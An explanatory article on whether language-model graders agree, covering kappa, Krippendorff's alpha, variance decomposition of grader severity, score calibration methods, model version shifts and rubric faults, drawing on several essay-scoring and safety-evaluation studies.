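# Can calibration or better rubrics make language-model graders agree, and where does improvement stop?

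## What does it mean for language-model graders to agree?

A language-model grader is a large language model used to score a text or pick the better of two. Most research papers call it an "LLM judge", and some call it an "autorater". Graders now mark student essays, bar-exam papers and answers to medical questions, but they mostly mark the output of other language models, which is produced faster than people can read it. A grader works from a rubric, which is a set of written scoring instructions. Each separate requirement in the rubric is a criterion. Several graders scoring the same items form a panel.

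Two models given the same rubric and the same text often return different scores. Whether that difference can be reduced depends on where it comes from. It also depends on what counts as a difference, since two graders can rank a set of essays identically even if they never give the same essay the same score.

A real rubric helps to fix ideas. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six graders answer yes or no to six questions about a chatbot's reply. Three of the criteria, in shortened form, run:

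- Refusal: did the model refuse outright to answer?
- Warnings: did the model give enough warnings?
- Safety: is the reply safe, meaning free of such things as hate speech, factual errors, or advice in a regulated field where bad guidance could do damage?

It is usually clear whether a reply contains a refusal. It is harder to judge whether it contains "enough" warnings, because each grader has to supply its own standard of enough. The full text of the Safety criterion is also oddly worded, since it opens with the question of whether the reply contains anything unsafe but then defines Yes as the verdict for a safe reply.

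### Exact agreement, kappa, alpha and correlation

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of items on which two graders give the same score. It doesn't correct for chance. Two graders that each independently say yes to a random 90% of items will agree on about 82% of them.

Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters, takes the luck out. Call the observed share of matches p_o, and call p_e the share that chance would produce given how often each grader uses each label. Then

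κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Plain kappa counts all mismatches equally, so on a five-point scale a 4 against a 5 counts as much as a 1 against a 5. Weighted versions count larger gaps more heavily.

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, copes with missing scores, and can take the size of a mismatch into account. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

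α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement observed within items and D_e is the disagreement one would expect if the scores had landed on the items by chance. Whoever computes alpha chooses how to measure the distance between two scores. For labels that are mere names, every mismatch counts as 1. For scores on an interval scale, where the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, the distance is the squared difference. The choice matters: Krippendorff's own demonstration data give 0.743 with the first distance and 0.849 with the second. Social scientists commonly want an alpha of at least 0.8 before they rely on a set of ratings, and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8.

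Correlation can be high even when graders give different scores. Pearson's r is high when two sets of scores lie close to some upward-sloping straight line. Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau compare only the rankings.

Suppose grader A gives four essays 1, 2, 3 and 4, and grader B gives the same essays 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1 and the exact agreement is 0%. For interval alpha, the squared difference on every essay is 1, so the observed disagreement, D_o, is 1. The expected disagreement, D_e, is the average squared difference across all 28 possible pairs of the eight pooled scores, which is 96 / 28, or about 3.43. Alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e = 1 − 1/3.43, or about 0.71. Subtracting one point from each of B's scores would reduce D_o to 0 and raise alpha to 1.

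Another grader, C, gives the essays scores of 2, 1, 4 and 3. C is also exactly one point away from A on every essay, but is above A on two and below on two. Alpha for A and C is 0.65, close to the 0.71 for A and B, but C has no surplus to subtract because its average already equals A's. Stretching C's scale won't make the scores match either.

| Scores | Exact agreement | Pearson correlation | Plain kappa | Interval alpha |
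|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1, 2, 3, 4; B: 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0% | 1 | −0.23 | 0.71 |
| A: 1, 2, 3, 4; B minus one point | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A: 1, 2, 3, 4; C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | 0% | 0.6 | −0.33 | 0.65 |
| A: 2, 2, 3, 3; B: 3, 3, 4, 4 | 0% | 1 | −0.33 | 0.13 |

In the bottom row, B still scores each essay exactly one point higher than A, but the four essays are closer in quality. The expected disagreement shrinks to about 1.14, and alpha drops from 0.71 to 0.13, although neither grader is less careful. An alpha from essays of very mixed quality is therefore not directly comparable to one from essays of similar quality.

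Comparing alpha with a rank correlation is an easy way to tell B's situation from C's. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, three graders scored 200 samples for each metric, and the two statistics were nearly identical, so where agreement was low, a difference in strictness alone could not explain it. But correlation cannot be computed when a grader gives every item the same score. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the grader sometimes gave all 15 model-written solutions the same score on a rubric dimension, so its correlation with the human reviewers on that dimension was undefined.

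### When one label dominates

Raw agreement can be misleading on yes/no criteria, because on many of them nearly every answer deserves the same verdict. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives an example with 100 items, ten of which meet a criterion. A grader that marks every item "unmet" is right on 90% of them but has a kappa of 0. A grader that finds five of the ten and makes no other mistakes is right on 95%, only five percentage points more, but has a kappa of about 0.64.

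The safety study has the same problem in live data. GPT-4o Mini wrote all the replies, answering one group of 300 requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields, such as whether an applicant should get a credit card, and another group of 56 requests about violence, crime, self-harm and similar subjects. Vishnubhotla and colleagues collected no human verdicts, so the table, which covers only English replies, shows only agreement between graders.

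| Criterion | Advice and decisions: raw agreement | Alpha | Violence and crime: raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Helpfulness | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 85.4% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 0.03 |
| Warnings | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |
| Explanation | 77.1% | 0.54 | 77.2% | 0.52 |
| Safety | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |

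The graders matched on Helpfulness 90% of the time in both groups, but alpha was 0.19 in the advice group and 0.78 in the violence group. Almost every reply in the advice group was helpful, so it was easy for the graders to match. In the violence group, the model refused some requests and answered others, so the graders had to tell helpful replies from unhelpful ones.

The alpha in the Safety row is just below zero, which means the graders disagreed slightly more than they would by chance. Much of this disagreement comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, which marked most of the advice replies unsafe on the ground that a language model should not give such advice. Across the study's six languages, Haiku's Safety verdicts matched those of the other graders only 45% of the time on average, compared with 79 to 85% for each of the other five. Haiku was arguably the one following the rubric, which lists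 advice in regulated fields among the things that can be unsafe.

Chance-corrected statistics can mislead in the other direction. On Refusal, six graders judging 300 replies produced 4,500 pairs of verdicts. Only about ten pairs differ, and the alpha of 0.40 depends on those few. The same replies translated into Arabic produced the same raw agreement, 99.8%, but an alpha of 0.60. When labels are that lopsided, a low coefficient may show only that there was too little for the graders to disagree about. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason, on data where human annotators had initially agreed on 49 of 50 items. Vishnubhotla and colleagues sensibly report the raw and corrected figures together and trust agreement only where both are high.

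Some evaluators instead use reliability coefficients from classical test theory, the mathematics behind school and psychological tests. These coefficients are appealing because they require neither a second grader nor human labels. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) examines one of them, KR-20, which measures how consistently the parts of a test rank the people who take it. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded short science answers against ten-element checklists and gave usable verdicts on 180 answers. KR-20 for those verdicts was 0.5223. Zhu had built the answers from the checklists and so knew the correct verdicts, for which KR-20 was 0.5231. The 0.52 therefore can't be read as the grader's reliability, because a grader that made no errors would get almost the same figure.

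The near-tie was partly luck, since errors that cluster within an answer can raise KR-20 while scattered ones lower it. But it also has a general cause. With one grader and one prompt, nothing on the grader's side varies, so the data can't separate its mistakes from the mix of answers. In Zhu's simulations, a grader with a fixed error rate of 4.72% produced a KR-20 anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how widely the answers differed in quality. Learning about the grader requires correct labels, several graders, or several phrasings of the prompt. Zhu used correct labels to show that Haiku was lenient, accepting 10.4% of the checklist elements that were absent and rejecting 0.1% of those that were present.

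### What a report of agreement should contain

Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on language-model graders and found that most leave out information a reader needs to interpret their agreement figures. They propose eleven reporting rules, beginning with the score scale because much else depends on it. On yes/no verdicts, Pearson's r, Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau, phi and the Matthews correlation are algebraically the same number, so reporting three of them gives no more evidence than reporting one. Kappa does add information, because it falls below that shared value whenever the grader's rate of yes verdicts differs from the human's, and the gap grows with the difference.

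Swapping the false positives with the false negatives changes none of these coefficients. A grader that is too harsh can therefore score the same on all of them as one that is too lenient, so Rao and Callison-Burch also want the full two-by-two table of verdicts, or at least precision and recall.

Abstentions also need a stated rule. Rao and Callison-Burch give a table of 100 items on which both the human and the grader may answer "cannot assess". Dropping the abstentions gives the grader an accuracy of 71%, counting them as "unmet" gives 70%, and keeping them as a third label gives 60%. The choice of averaging method can also hide weak agreement on a criterion. If a rubric has one easy, common criterion (kappa 0.9) and one hard, rare one (kappa 0.2), pooling all the verdicts gives a kappa near 0.85, while averaging the two kappas gives 0.55. For a panel, the advice is to report one agreement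 statistic together with each grader's own table.

### Agreement with whom?

All these statistics can compare a grader with another grader or with a person, and researchers call both "agreement". Inter-grader agreement is how closely different graders' scores match on the same items. Human agreement is how closely a grader's or panel's scores match those of human raters.

Two graders that both reproduce the human scores exactly must also match each other, but graders can match each other without matching the humans, who might have ranked the essays in the opposite order. Han and Kim (2026) therefore treated agreement between graders and agreement with humans as separate outcomes in their experiment on rubric repair. As their title, *Agreement Without Alignment*, suggests, they found that graders could agree with each other without agreeing with humans. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026)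 likewise argues that consensus among models is not alignment with people.

A grader's agreement with humans can also be measured in more than one way. One can pool the human ratings into a single label, such as their median, and compare the grader with that, or treat the grader as one more rater and compare it with each human in turn. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) uses both methods and compares the results with how well the humans agree with each other. Selecting items on which people disagreed necessarily lowers this human baseline, which makes it hard to tell how much of any gap is due to the grader.

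Measuring agreement between graders is useful even when agreement carries no information about accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that items on which a panel disagrees may be ones where the rubric does not clearly settle the verdict, and that finding them requires no human labels.

### Where disagreement comes from

*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), a study of numerical measures that language models extract from text, uses a simple statistical model that suits graders well:

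score = overall average + item effect + grader effect + remainder

The item effect is the part that all graders pick up, and ideally it would be nearly everything. The grader effect is severity, a grader's tendency to score low or high across all items; grader B above has it and nothing else. The remainder holds item-specific disagreement, meaning differences about particular items that persist once severity is gone, as with grader C. If each grader scores each item only once, the remainder also contains run-to-run variation, the differences between repeated scores of one item by one grader. Only repetition can separate the two. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring built on more than 110,000 calls to models, has the design this requires: every grader scores every essay, more than once. (In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, severity and the remainder each made up about a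 third of the variance.)

Each component has its own remedy. Score calibration addresses severity by adjusting a grader's scores afterwards to fit a sample scored by humans, in the simplest case by subtracting a constant. Few-shot calibration puts already scored examples into the prompt to correct severity before grading starts, and it may also change how the grader reads the criteria. Averaging several runs or lowering the model's sampling randomness can reduce run-to-run variation, but neither helps with a grader that misreads a criterion the same way every time.

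Item-specific disagreement is harder to reduce, because adjusting a grader's whole scale cannot remove it. People try scored examples here too, or they split a broad criterion into narrow ones and have the grader score each separately. It is also common to average scores across a panel, which may make the final score more stable but doesn't reduce disagreement among the graders.

Two causes of these components are in the rubric, so the statistical model does not identify them. One is unclear wording. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that a single grader sometimes took "explanation" to mean the reasoning behind an answer and sometimes supporting evidence. The remedy is to rewrite the criterion, but the rewrite must settle the ambiguity. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, a grader chose the better of two answers, despite its plain presentation, 92% of the time under one version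 of its instructions and 93 to 95% under two faithful paraphrases. A version that required a tie whenever the final answers matched produced ties in every case.

Unclear wording can make a grader look harsh. In the safety study, Haiku's explanations suggest that it interpreted one clause differently from the other graders. Its scores alone make it look like a harsh grader, and subtracting a constant might even bring them into line with the others.

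The other cause is an underdetermined rubric, one that permits more than one verdict on an item even when the grader scores every criterion correctly. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* describes the same condition, in which a rater may find several ratings reasonable but must pick one. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gives an example from Thai bar-exam essays. Three examiners and three language models all noticed the same missing citation, but they disagreed about which score band such an answer belongs in, which the regulation doesn't specify. The three models all chose the same middle band, so a panel of only those models would have shown no disagreement. Unlike a misreading, this disagreement could not have been resolved by rereading the answer. Someone with authority over the exam has to decide which band applies,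 or the scoring has to allow more than one acceptable mark.

Structural disagreement is disagreement between graders that remains after researchers have tried remedies for wording, examples, format, score scale and run-to-run variation. Because the definition depends on what they have tried, an experiment that only rewrote the criteria has not yet found structural disagreement, however much the graders still differ. A later model or a better rubric might also remove disagreement that looks structural today.

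## How much of the disagreement is a difference in strictness, and does rescaling scores remove it?

Differences in strictness are the easiest kind of disagreement to remove, because shifting a grader's scores by a constant is enough. How much this helps depends on how much of the disagreement comes from strictness. The fullest measurement is in *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit of essay grading that Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli completed in August 2026. Sunkavalli pre-registered the main analyses before collecting any scores. The calibration tests came afterwards and are exploratory.

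### Twelve graders, 219 points apart

The main dataset is 977 Portuguese practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Each essay is scored out of 1,000, with up to 200 points for each of five competencies. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored every essay three times under the same rubric. Each essay also has one human score, from public websites where students send practice essays for correction. Nobody recorded who gave these scores, so Sunkavalli uses them mainly to set the zero point of the severity scale. Setting zero at the models' average instead does not change the order of the graders or the distances between them.

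The most lenient of the twelve graders, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores. The harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them, or 219 points below Llama on the same essays. The other ten also averaged below the human scores. Yet all twelve graders' scores correlate with the human scores to a similar degree, between 0.47 and 0.56, with Llama at 0.50 and Sonnet at 0.53. These correlations give little reason to prefer one grader to another, and they don't show that the choice could change a student's mark by a fifth of the scale.

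Sunkavalli repeated the exercise with eleven of the graders on 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a 2012 competition dataset in which two trained human raters scored every essay. All eleven graders were harsher than the human raters on all four sets of essays. The gap between the harshest and the most lenient grader was 15 to 33% of the score range, while the two human raters' averages differed by 1% or less. That comparison is a little unfair because it compares the extremes of eleven graders with a single pair of people. Measured by standard deviation instead, the graders' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'.

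### Splitting the variance

Each grader scored each essay three times, so Sunkavalli could estimate each source of variation separately. The spread of a grader's three scores for one essay gives the run-to-run variation. To isolate a grader's particular reaction to an essay, the analysis averages the three scores and subtracts the grader's general severity and the essay's general quality. The variance of what remains still includes a third of the run-to-run variance, so the analysis subtracts that too. The spread of the graders' overall averages gives the variation in severity, after a similar correction, and the spread of the essays' averages gives the differences in quality that graders are meant to detect. The analysis also separates out differences between the eight essay topics. The last column below is the square root of each variance, which gives the typical size of that variation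 in points.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total | Typical size in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay (within a topic) | 13,716 | 56.7% | 117 |
| Topic | 836 | 3.5% | 29 |
| Grader (severity) | 4,048 | 16.7% | 64 |
| Grader by essay | 3,471 | 14.3% | 59 |
| Grader by topic | 245 | 1.0% | 16 |
| Repetition | 1,877 | 7.8% | 43 |

The first two rows are differences between essays, which all the graders pick up. The other four are differences between scores of the same essay, and they add up to 9,641. Severity makes up 42% of that sum, grader by essay 36%, and repetition 19%. Shifting each grader's scores by a constant can remove severity, the largest source of disagreement, but more than half of the total would remain.

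These components also imply how well two single scores from randomly chosen graders would agree. Divide the variance that comes from essays and topics by the total, and the result is roughly what interval alpha would be:

- as scored: 14,552 / 24,193 = 0.60
- with every grader's mean offset removed: 14,552 / 20,145 = 0.72
- with repetition noise removed as well: 14,552 / 18,268 = 0.80

The typical (root-mean-square) gap between two graders' scores for the same essay is 139 points at the start, 106 without the offsets, and 86 without the repetition noise as well. Alpha rises from below Krippendorff's lower threshold of 0.667 to about his upper threshold of 0.8, but only if both corrections are perfect. These figures measure agreement between graders, and none of this requires human scores. Subtracting each grader's average over a shared batch of essays is enough to remove the offsets.

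Most of the repetition noise is also easy to remove. Sunkavalli ran the graders at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words). Lowering it to zero removed 38% to 100% of the repetition variance, depending on the grader, but changed severity by at most 9 points.

Inconsistency between repeated runs can matter more when a grader has to pick the better of two texts. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two older OpenAI models 29 pairs of good answers and asked for a verdict on each pair 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a grader's verdicts went against its own majority. Setting the temperature to zero reduced this inconsistency but did not eliminate it. The two graders agreed with each other on 76% of the pairs, a kappa of 0.51. Rescaling does not apply to verdicts like these because they are choices between texts and have no scores to adjust.

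Severity does not always account for as much as the 42% in Sunkavalli's audit. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) reports a similar split for seven older models, from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which marked 120 pieces of Chinese writing by 30 students on a scale of 0 to 6. It estimates that severity accounts for only 7% of the variance among the models' scores for the same story, and none of the variance among their scores for the same email. Severity that changed from one task to the next adds another 14% for stories and 31% for emails. The remaining 79% and 69% come from graders reacting differently to particular students' work, mixed with run-to-run variation. Subtracting one constant per grader would therefore have removed almost none of the variance. The sample is small, and the prompts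 contained already scored examples, which may have aligned the graders' scales beforehand. Still, Sunkavalli's figure describes one panel on one exam, so an evaluator has to measure severity again in a new setting before relying on a correction for it.

### Three ways to recalibrate

Aligning graders with people requires human scores. Score calibration uses texts that both people and the grader have scored, called anchors, to derive a rule for converting the grader's scores on other texts.

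The simplest rule is a mean offset, which adds the difference between the average human score and the average grader score. Linear calibration uses a straight line,

new score = a + b × old score

so it can also stretch or squeeze the grader's scale. Equipercentile calibration matches ranks. If 30% of the grader's scores are at or below 440, and 30% of the human scores are at or below 560, then a 440 becomes a 560. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, who call it quantile matching, write the rule as

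g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j))

where F_J(j) is the share of grader scores at or below j, and F_H⁻¹ looks up the human score with the same share at or below it.

As long as b is positive, none of these rules can put a lower-scored essay above a higher-scored one, so they should not improve how well a grader's ranking matches people's. Subasic and colleagues confirmed this by comparing 17 calibration methods on five datasets with four graders, including GPT-5 and Kimi K3. Fourteen of the methods significantly reduced the error against human scores, but the median rank correlation with people was 0.494 both before and after calibration.

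Sunkavalli tested the three rules on 400 of the Portuguese essays, using 100 others as anchors, and repeated this over 200 random splits. The first column of figures is the root-mean-square error against the human scores, averaged over the twelve graders. The last two columns are for one harsh grader, Amazon's Nova Lite, with a pass mark of 600. A false fail is an essay that passes on the human score but fails on the grader's.

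| Calibration | Error against human scores | False fails | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190.7 | 56% | 1% |
| Mean offset | 160.4 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear | 154.2 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile | 177.5 | 14% | 14% |

The first few anchors give most of the benefit. A mean offset lowers the error to 167 with ten anchors, 162 with thirty, and 160 with a hundred. The difference between the offset and the line is too small to distinguish from chance.

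Without calibration, Nova Lite wrongly failed more than half of all the essays. A mean offset corrects most of these errors but turns some of the false fails into false passes, and 26% of all essays still get the wrong result. Sunkavalli concludes that no grader in the panel should make pass/fail decisions unassisted. On one English set, with a pass mark of 4 out of 6 and the second human rater's score as the standard, the uncalibrated graders wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays, while the first human rater wrongly failed 4%.

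### Where the error stops falling

Why does the error stop near 154 points? A little algebra answers this almost exactly. Once the averages match, the error depends on the spread of the human scores (σ_h), the spread of the grader's scores (σ_g) and the correlation between them (r):

error² = σ_h² + σ_g² − 2 r σ_h σ_g

Sunkavalli equates 133 points with 0.74 human standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 180 points. The variance table implies a standard deviation of about 137 points for a typical grader's averaged scores, and the twelve correlations average 0.515. With these values, the calculated error after a mean offset is about 160 points, which matches the error Sunkavalli measured.

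The best-fitting straight line leaves an error of σ_h√(1 − r²), or 154. Equipercentile calibration gives the grader's scores the same spread as the humans', so its error is σ_h√(2(1 − r)), or 177. Sunkavalli attributes the poor equipercentile result to overfitting to chance patterns in the anchors, but the arithmetic suggests that more anchors would hardly have helped. When a grader's scores correlate with human scores at only about 0.5, stretching them to the human range also stretches the mistakes. The straight line has a smaller error because it pulls every score about a third of the way towards the average.

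By the same figures, giving every essay the average human score would produce an error of about 180. The uncalibrated panel's error was higher than this baseline on average, and the best calibration brought it about 14% below the baseline. Some of the remaining error comes from the human scores, whose raters are unknown. A second trained rater scored the English essays, which allows a fairer comparison. On those essays, the best graders correlated with one human rater at 0.51 to 0.69, while the other human correlated with that rater at 0.62 to 0.77.

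Low error on each essay and a human-like spread of scores are different goals, and the right rescaling rule depends on which one the evaluator needs. Someone tracking the share of students who reach a certain level needs the spread. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) describes a way to convert every grader's scores so that their distribution matches that of human scores on a fixed set of anchor conversations, which lets researchers compare scores from a new model with those from older ones. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) used an intermediate approach for a panel of three graders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They used 330 scores from panels of specialists to fit an isotonic regression, which finds the curve with the smallest squared error that never goes down.

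The number of anchors limits how flexible the correction can be. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a linear correction with a neural network that reshapes the whole distribution. With 100 anchors, the linear correction gave the better distribution and tied with the network on error per item. With 1,500, the network did better on every measure.

A calibration rule can reduce error below the floor set by the correlation only if it uses more than one score. In *LLM-RUBRIC*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 nine questions about each of 223 conversations between a person and a technical-support chatbot. Eight covered particular qualities, such as conciseness and citations, and the ninth covered the user's overall satisfaction on a scale of 1 to 4. They then trained a small neural network to predict each human judge's own satisfaction score. With only GPT-3.5's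 answer to the overall question as input, the error fell from 0.901 to 0.784, barely better than the 0.82 from always guessing the average. With all nine answers, the error fell to 0.422 and the correlation with the human scores rose from 0.143 to 0.350.

Rescaling the single score along a rising line or curve could not have produced the rise in rank correlation. The error figure needs more caution because, by the formula above, a correlation of 0.35 should leave an error of about 0.77, so the two statistics cannot both describe the same pooled set of predictions. Much of the gain also came from learning the habits of individual human judges, since a version of the network that treated them all alike had an error of 0.601. Hashemi and colleagues measured human agreement with one grader and did not test whether several graders treated this way would agree with each other.

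### Offsets that move

A mean offset fully corrects a grader's scores only if the grader is equally harsh on every essay. Suppose a grader gives 400 to an essay that people scored at 300, and 600 to one they scored at 900. Its scores are 100 points too low on average. Adding 100 to each raises them to 500 and 700, which reduces the error on the strong essay from 300 points to 200 but doubles the error on the weak one from 100 to 200.

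In the Portuguese data, the graders averaged 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below it on the strongest fifth. But much of that could be a statistical artefact. Human scores are partly luck, so the lowest-scored essays include some that got an unluckily low mark, and the highest-scored include some that got a luckily high one. Even a perfectly fair second rater would therefore score above the first on the weakest essays and below on the strongest.

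Sunkavalli used the two human raters of the English essays to rule this out, sorting the essays by the first rater's score and comparing the graders' scores with the second's. On two of the four sets, all eleven graders still scored weak essays more generously than strong ones. The pattern was absent on a third set and reversed on a set of long narratives, so the size and direction of the effect depend on the exam. Where the effect exists, linear or equipercentile rescaling can correct it, but only by stretching the graders' scores, and with correlations this low, stretching increases the errors on individual essays.

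The offset also depends on the wording of the rubric. Sunkavalli had the graders score a sample again with a paraphrased rubric and compared their order from harshest to most lenient. The two orders nearly matched in Portuguese (Kendall's tau 0.89, where 1 is an identical order) but less so in English (0.56), although the gap between the harshest and most lenient graders on the set he reports stayed similar, at 26% of the range against 33%. Asking for one overall score instead of five competency scores shifted individual graders by amounts ranging from 0.79 human standard deviations in one direction to 0.41 in the other. Each grader's offset therefore has to be fitted again when the rubric is rewritten.

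Replacing the grader with a newer version has the same effect. Each of the five replacements in the audit shifted the average score on the Portuguese essays by more than chance would explain.

| Change of version | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

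The shifts go in different directions, even within one company's line of models. Sunkavalli accessed all the models through a single hosting platform, so the platform's software may have caused some of the shifts. Either way, a school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two terms would have seen its students' scores fall by 133 points even if their writing was no worse.

Calibration works best on this problem. Fitting a separate offset for each version on 100 anchors shrinks the false decline to nearly zero on average, and to within 13 points of zero in 95% of cases. Detecting a shift takes even less work. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions reliably revealed four of the five shifts, and the smallest one needed about 100 essays. Agreement with the human scores clearly changed in four of the five cases. Sunkavalli had predicted that it would hold steady while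 severity changed, which would have made such shifts hard to see.

An offset cannot correct some version changes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), replacing Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 as a reviewer of proposals changed 59% of the proposals selected for the top 30%. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. A calibration rule can raise or lower that score, but it cannot separate the proposals that share it.

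### Is the gap mostly a different baseline?

Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, interpret the gap between graders and people more optimistically. They compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human annotators on 242 spoken customer-service conversations between a software agent and retail or telecom customers. The graders tended to give high scores on the same measures as people did, even where the numbers differed. Singh and colleagues interpret this as a difference in baseline and recommend a separate linear correction for each measure.

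Their own figures support that in only one of the two industries. Across ten measures, the correlation between the human averages and the graders' averages is 0.91 for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for GPT-5 in retail, but only 0.30 and 0.59 in telecom. Even the retail correlations overstate the agreement. Nine of the ten measures have human averages between 0 and 1, but the tenth, a count of the turns the agent needed to recover from an error, has a human average of 2.5. One point so far from the rest can produce a high correlation almost by itself. When I recalculate from the published averages without it, the retail correlations fall to about 0.70 and 0.76.

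Singh and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit. The study compares averages over whole sets of conversations, and two sets of averages can line up perfectly even when the scores for individual conversations do not. It therefore measures human agreement very coarsely and can't reveal disagreement about individual conversations.

The largest gap between human and model scores in telecom also seems to reflect more than a difference in baseline strictness. It is in the share of irreversible actions, such as cancelling a plan, that the agent took only after the customer had explicitly confirmed them. People put this share at 0.99, while both model graders put it at about 0.2. Singh and colleagues trace the gap partly to calls in which the agent handed a risky request to a human colleague. The rubric allowed a handoff to count as either good judgement or an unfinished task, and the graders'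 verdicts switched between the two.

The two graders differ on another measure, confirmation precision, which is the share of the agent's clarifying questions that were necessary. In one of the three retail set-ups, the published ratios imply an average of about 0.97 from GPT-4.1 and 0.25 from GPT-5, compared with a human average of 0.48. Separate offsets could make the two graders' averages equal, but the averages don't show whether the graders would then identify the same questions as unnecessary.

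### Strictness about explicit criteria

Differences in strictness also appear where the rubric is perfectly clear. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) studied graders that supply the reward in reinforcement learning. A small model writes answers to medical or scientific questions, a grader scores each answer against a list of required items, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Liu and colleagues trained the same model with five graders in turn, keeping the rubrics fixed. The trained models' scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training.

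A constant difference in severity cannot explain that range. The training method compares each answer only with the model's other answers to the same question, so adding a point to all of a grader's scores would have no effect. The graders must have differed in which answers they preferred, unless the range reflects chance differences between training runs.

In further runs, Liu and colleagues paired GPT-4o-mini with a DeepSeek model and removed the answers whose two ratings were too far apart, about a quarter of 25,600. GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating on 99.61% of the removed answers, which looks like a pure difference in strictness.

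GPT-4o-mini is more lenient than DeepSeek about rubric violations, but how much more depends on the violation. One rubric required a statement that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, and the answer argued that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 4.99 out of 5, and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. Another rubric required both the name of a hormone and the process it controls, and the answer gave only the hormone. GPT-4o-mini rated that answer 4.00, and DeepSeek rated it 2.63. Subtracting 1.37 points from GPT-4o-mini's ratings would make the two graders match in the second case, but it would leave a gap of 1.66 in the first and lower the scores of answers that both graders rate as flawless. Most of this disagreement would therefore count as item-specific, even though GPT-4o-mini nearly always gives the higher rating.

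Discarding the most disputed answers worked better than averaging the two graders' scores. Training on the average of DeepSeek's and Gemini's ratings gave 0.307 on HealthBench, compared with 0.338 from DeepSeek's ratings alone. Leaving out the roughly 5% of answers on which the graders disagreed most raised the result to 0.347. Liu and colleagues attribute the disagreement in the two cases to how strictly each grader applied the rubric items, because the items were already explicit and clearer wording would have fixed little.

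## Does rewriting unclear criteria make graders agree?

Rescaling can't resolve a disagreement about what a criterion means, such as how many warnings are "enough". The obvious fix is to specify the number. Evaluators often clarify criteria this way, but few have measured whether it makes different graders agree more. Han and Kim ran the most direct test in October 2026. Their rewrites clearly raised agreement between graders on one of three datasets, but did not detectably improve agreement with human raters on any.

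### Which faults in a rubric cause disagreement?

A rubric can be clear and still be bad. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics and sorted the faults into nine types. The examples below are adapted from that paper.

| Fault | Kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Reliability | Ten points if a summary is clear and detailed enough |
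| Ungrounded verification | Reliability | Ten points if the totals of 30 invoices are correct, with no list of the correct totals |
| Bundled requirements | Reliability | Ten points, all or nothing, for being clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging |
| Missing criteria | Content validity | The task asks for a 200-word email with a subject line, but the rubric covers only tone and grammar |
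| Rigidity | Content validity | Only one programming library counts, though the task allows any |
| Redundancy | Content validity | Separate points for clear writing, clarity of prose and being easy to understand |
| Hackability | Content validity | Points for ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not |
| Misalignment | Content validity | Points for academic citations in a haiku about winter |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Content validity | Five points for a memo's filename, one for its recommendation |

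A rubric can be unreliable, so that two careful graders reach different scores, or it can lack content validity, so that it measures the wrong thing. Graders can agree perfectly while measuring the wrong thing, so a rubric may still be bad even when they agree. For example, if a rubric for haiku asks for citations, any panel will agree that a haiku has none, but the rubric shouldn't ask for them.

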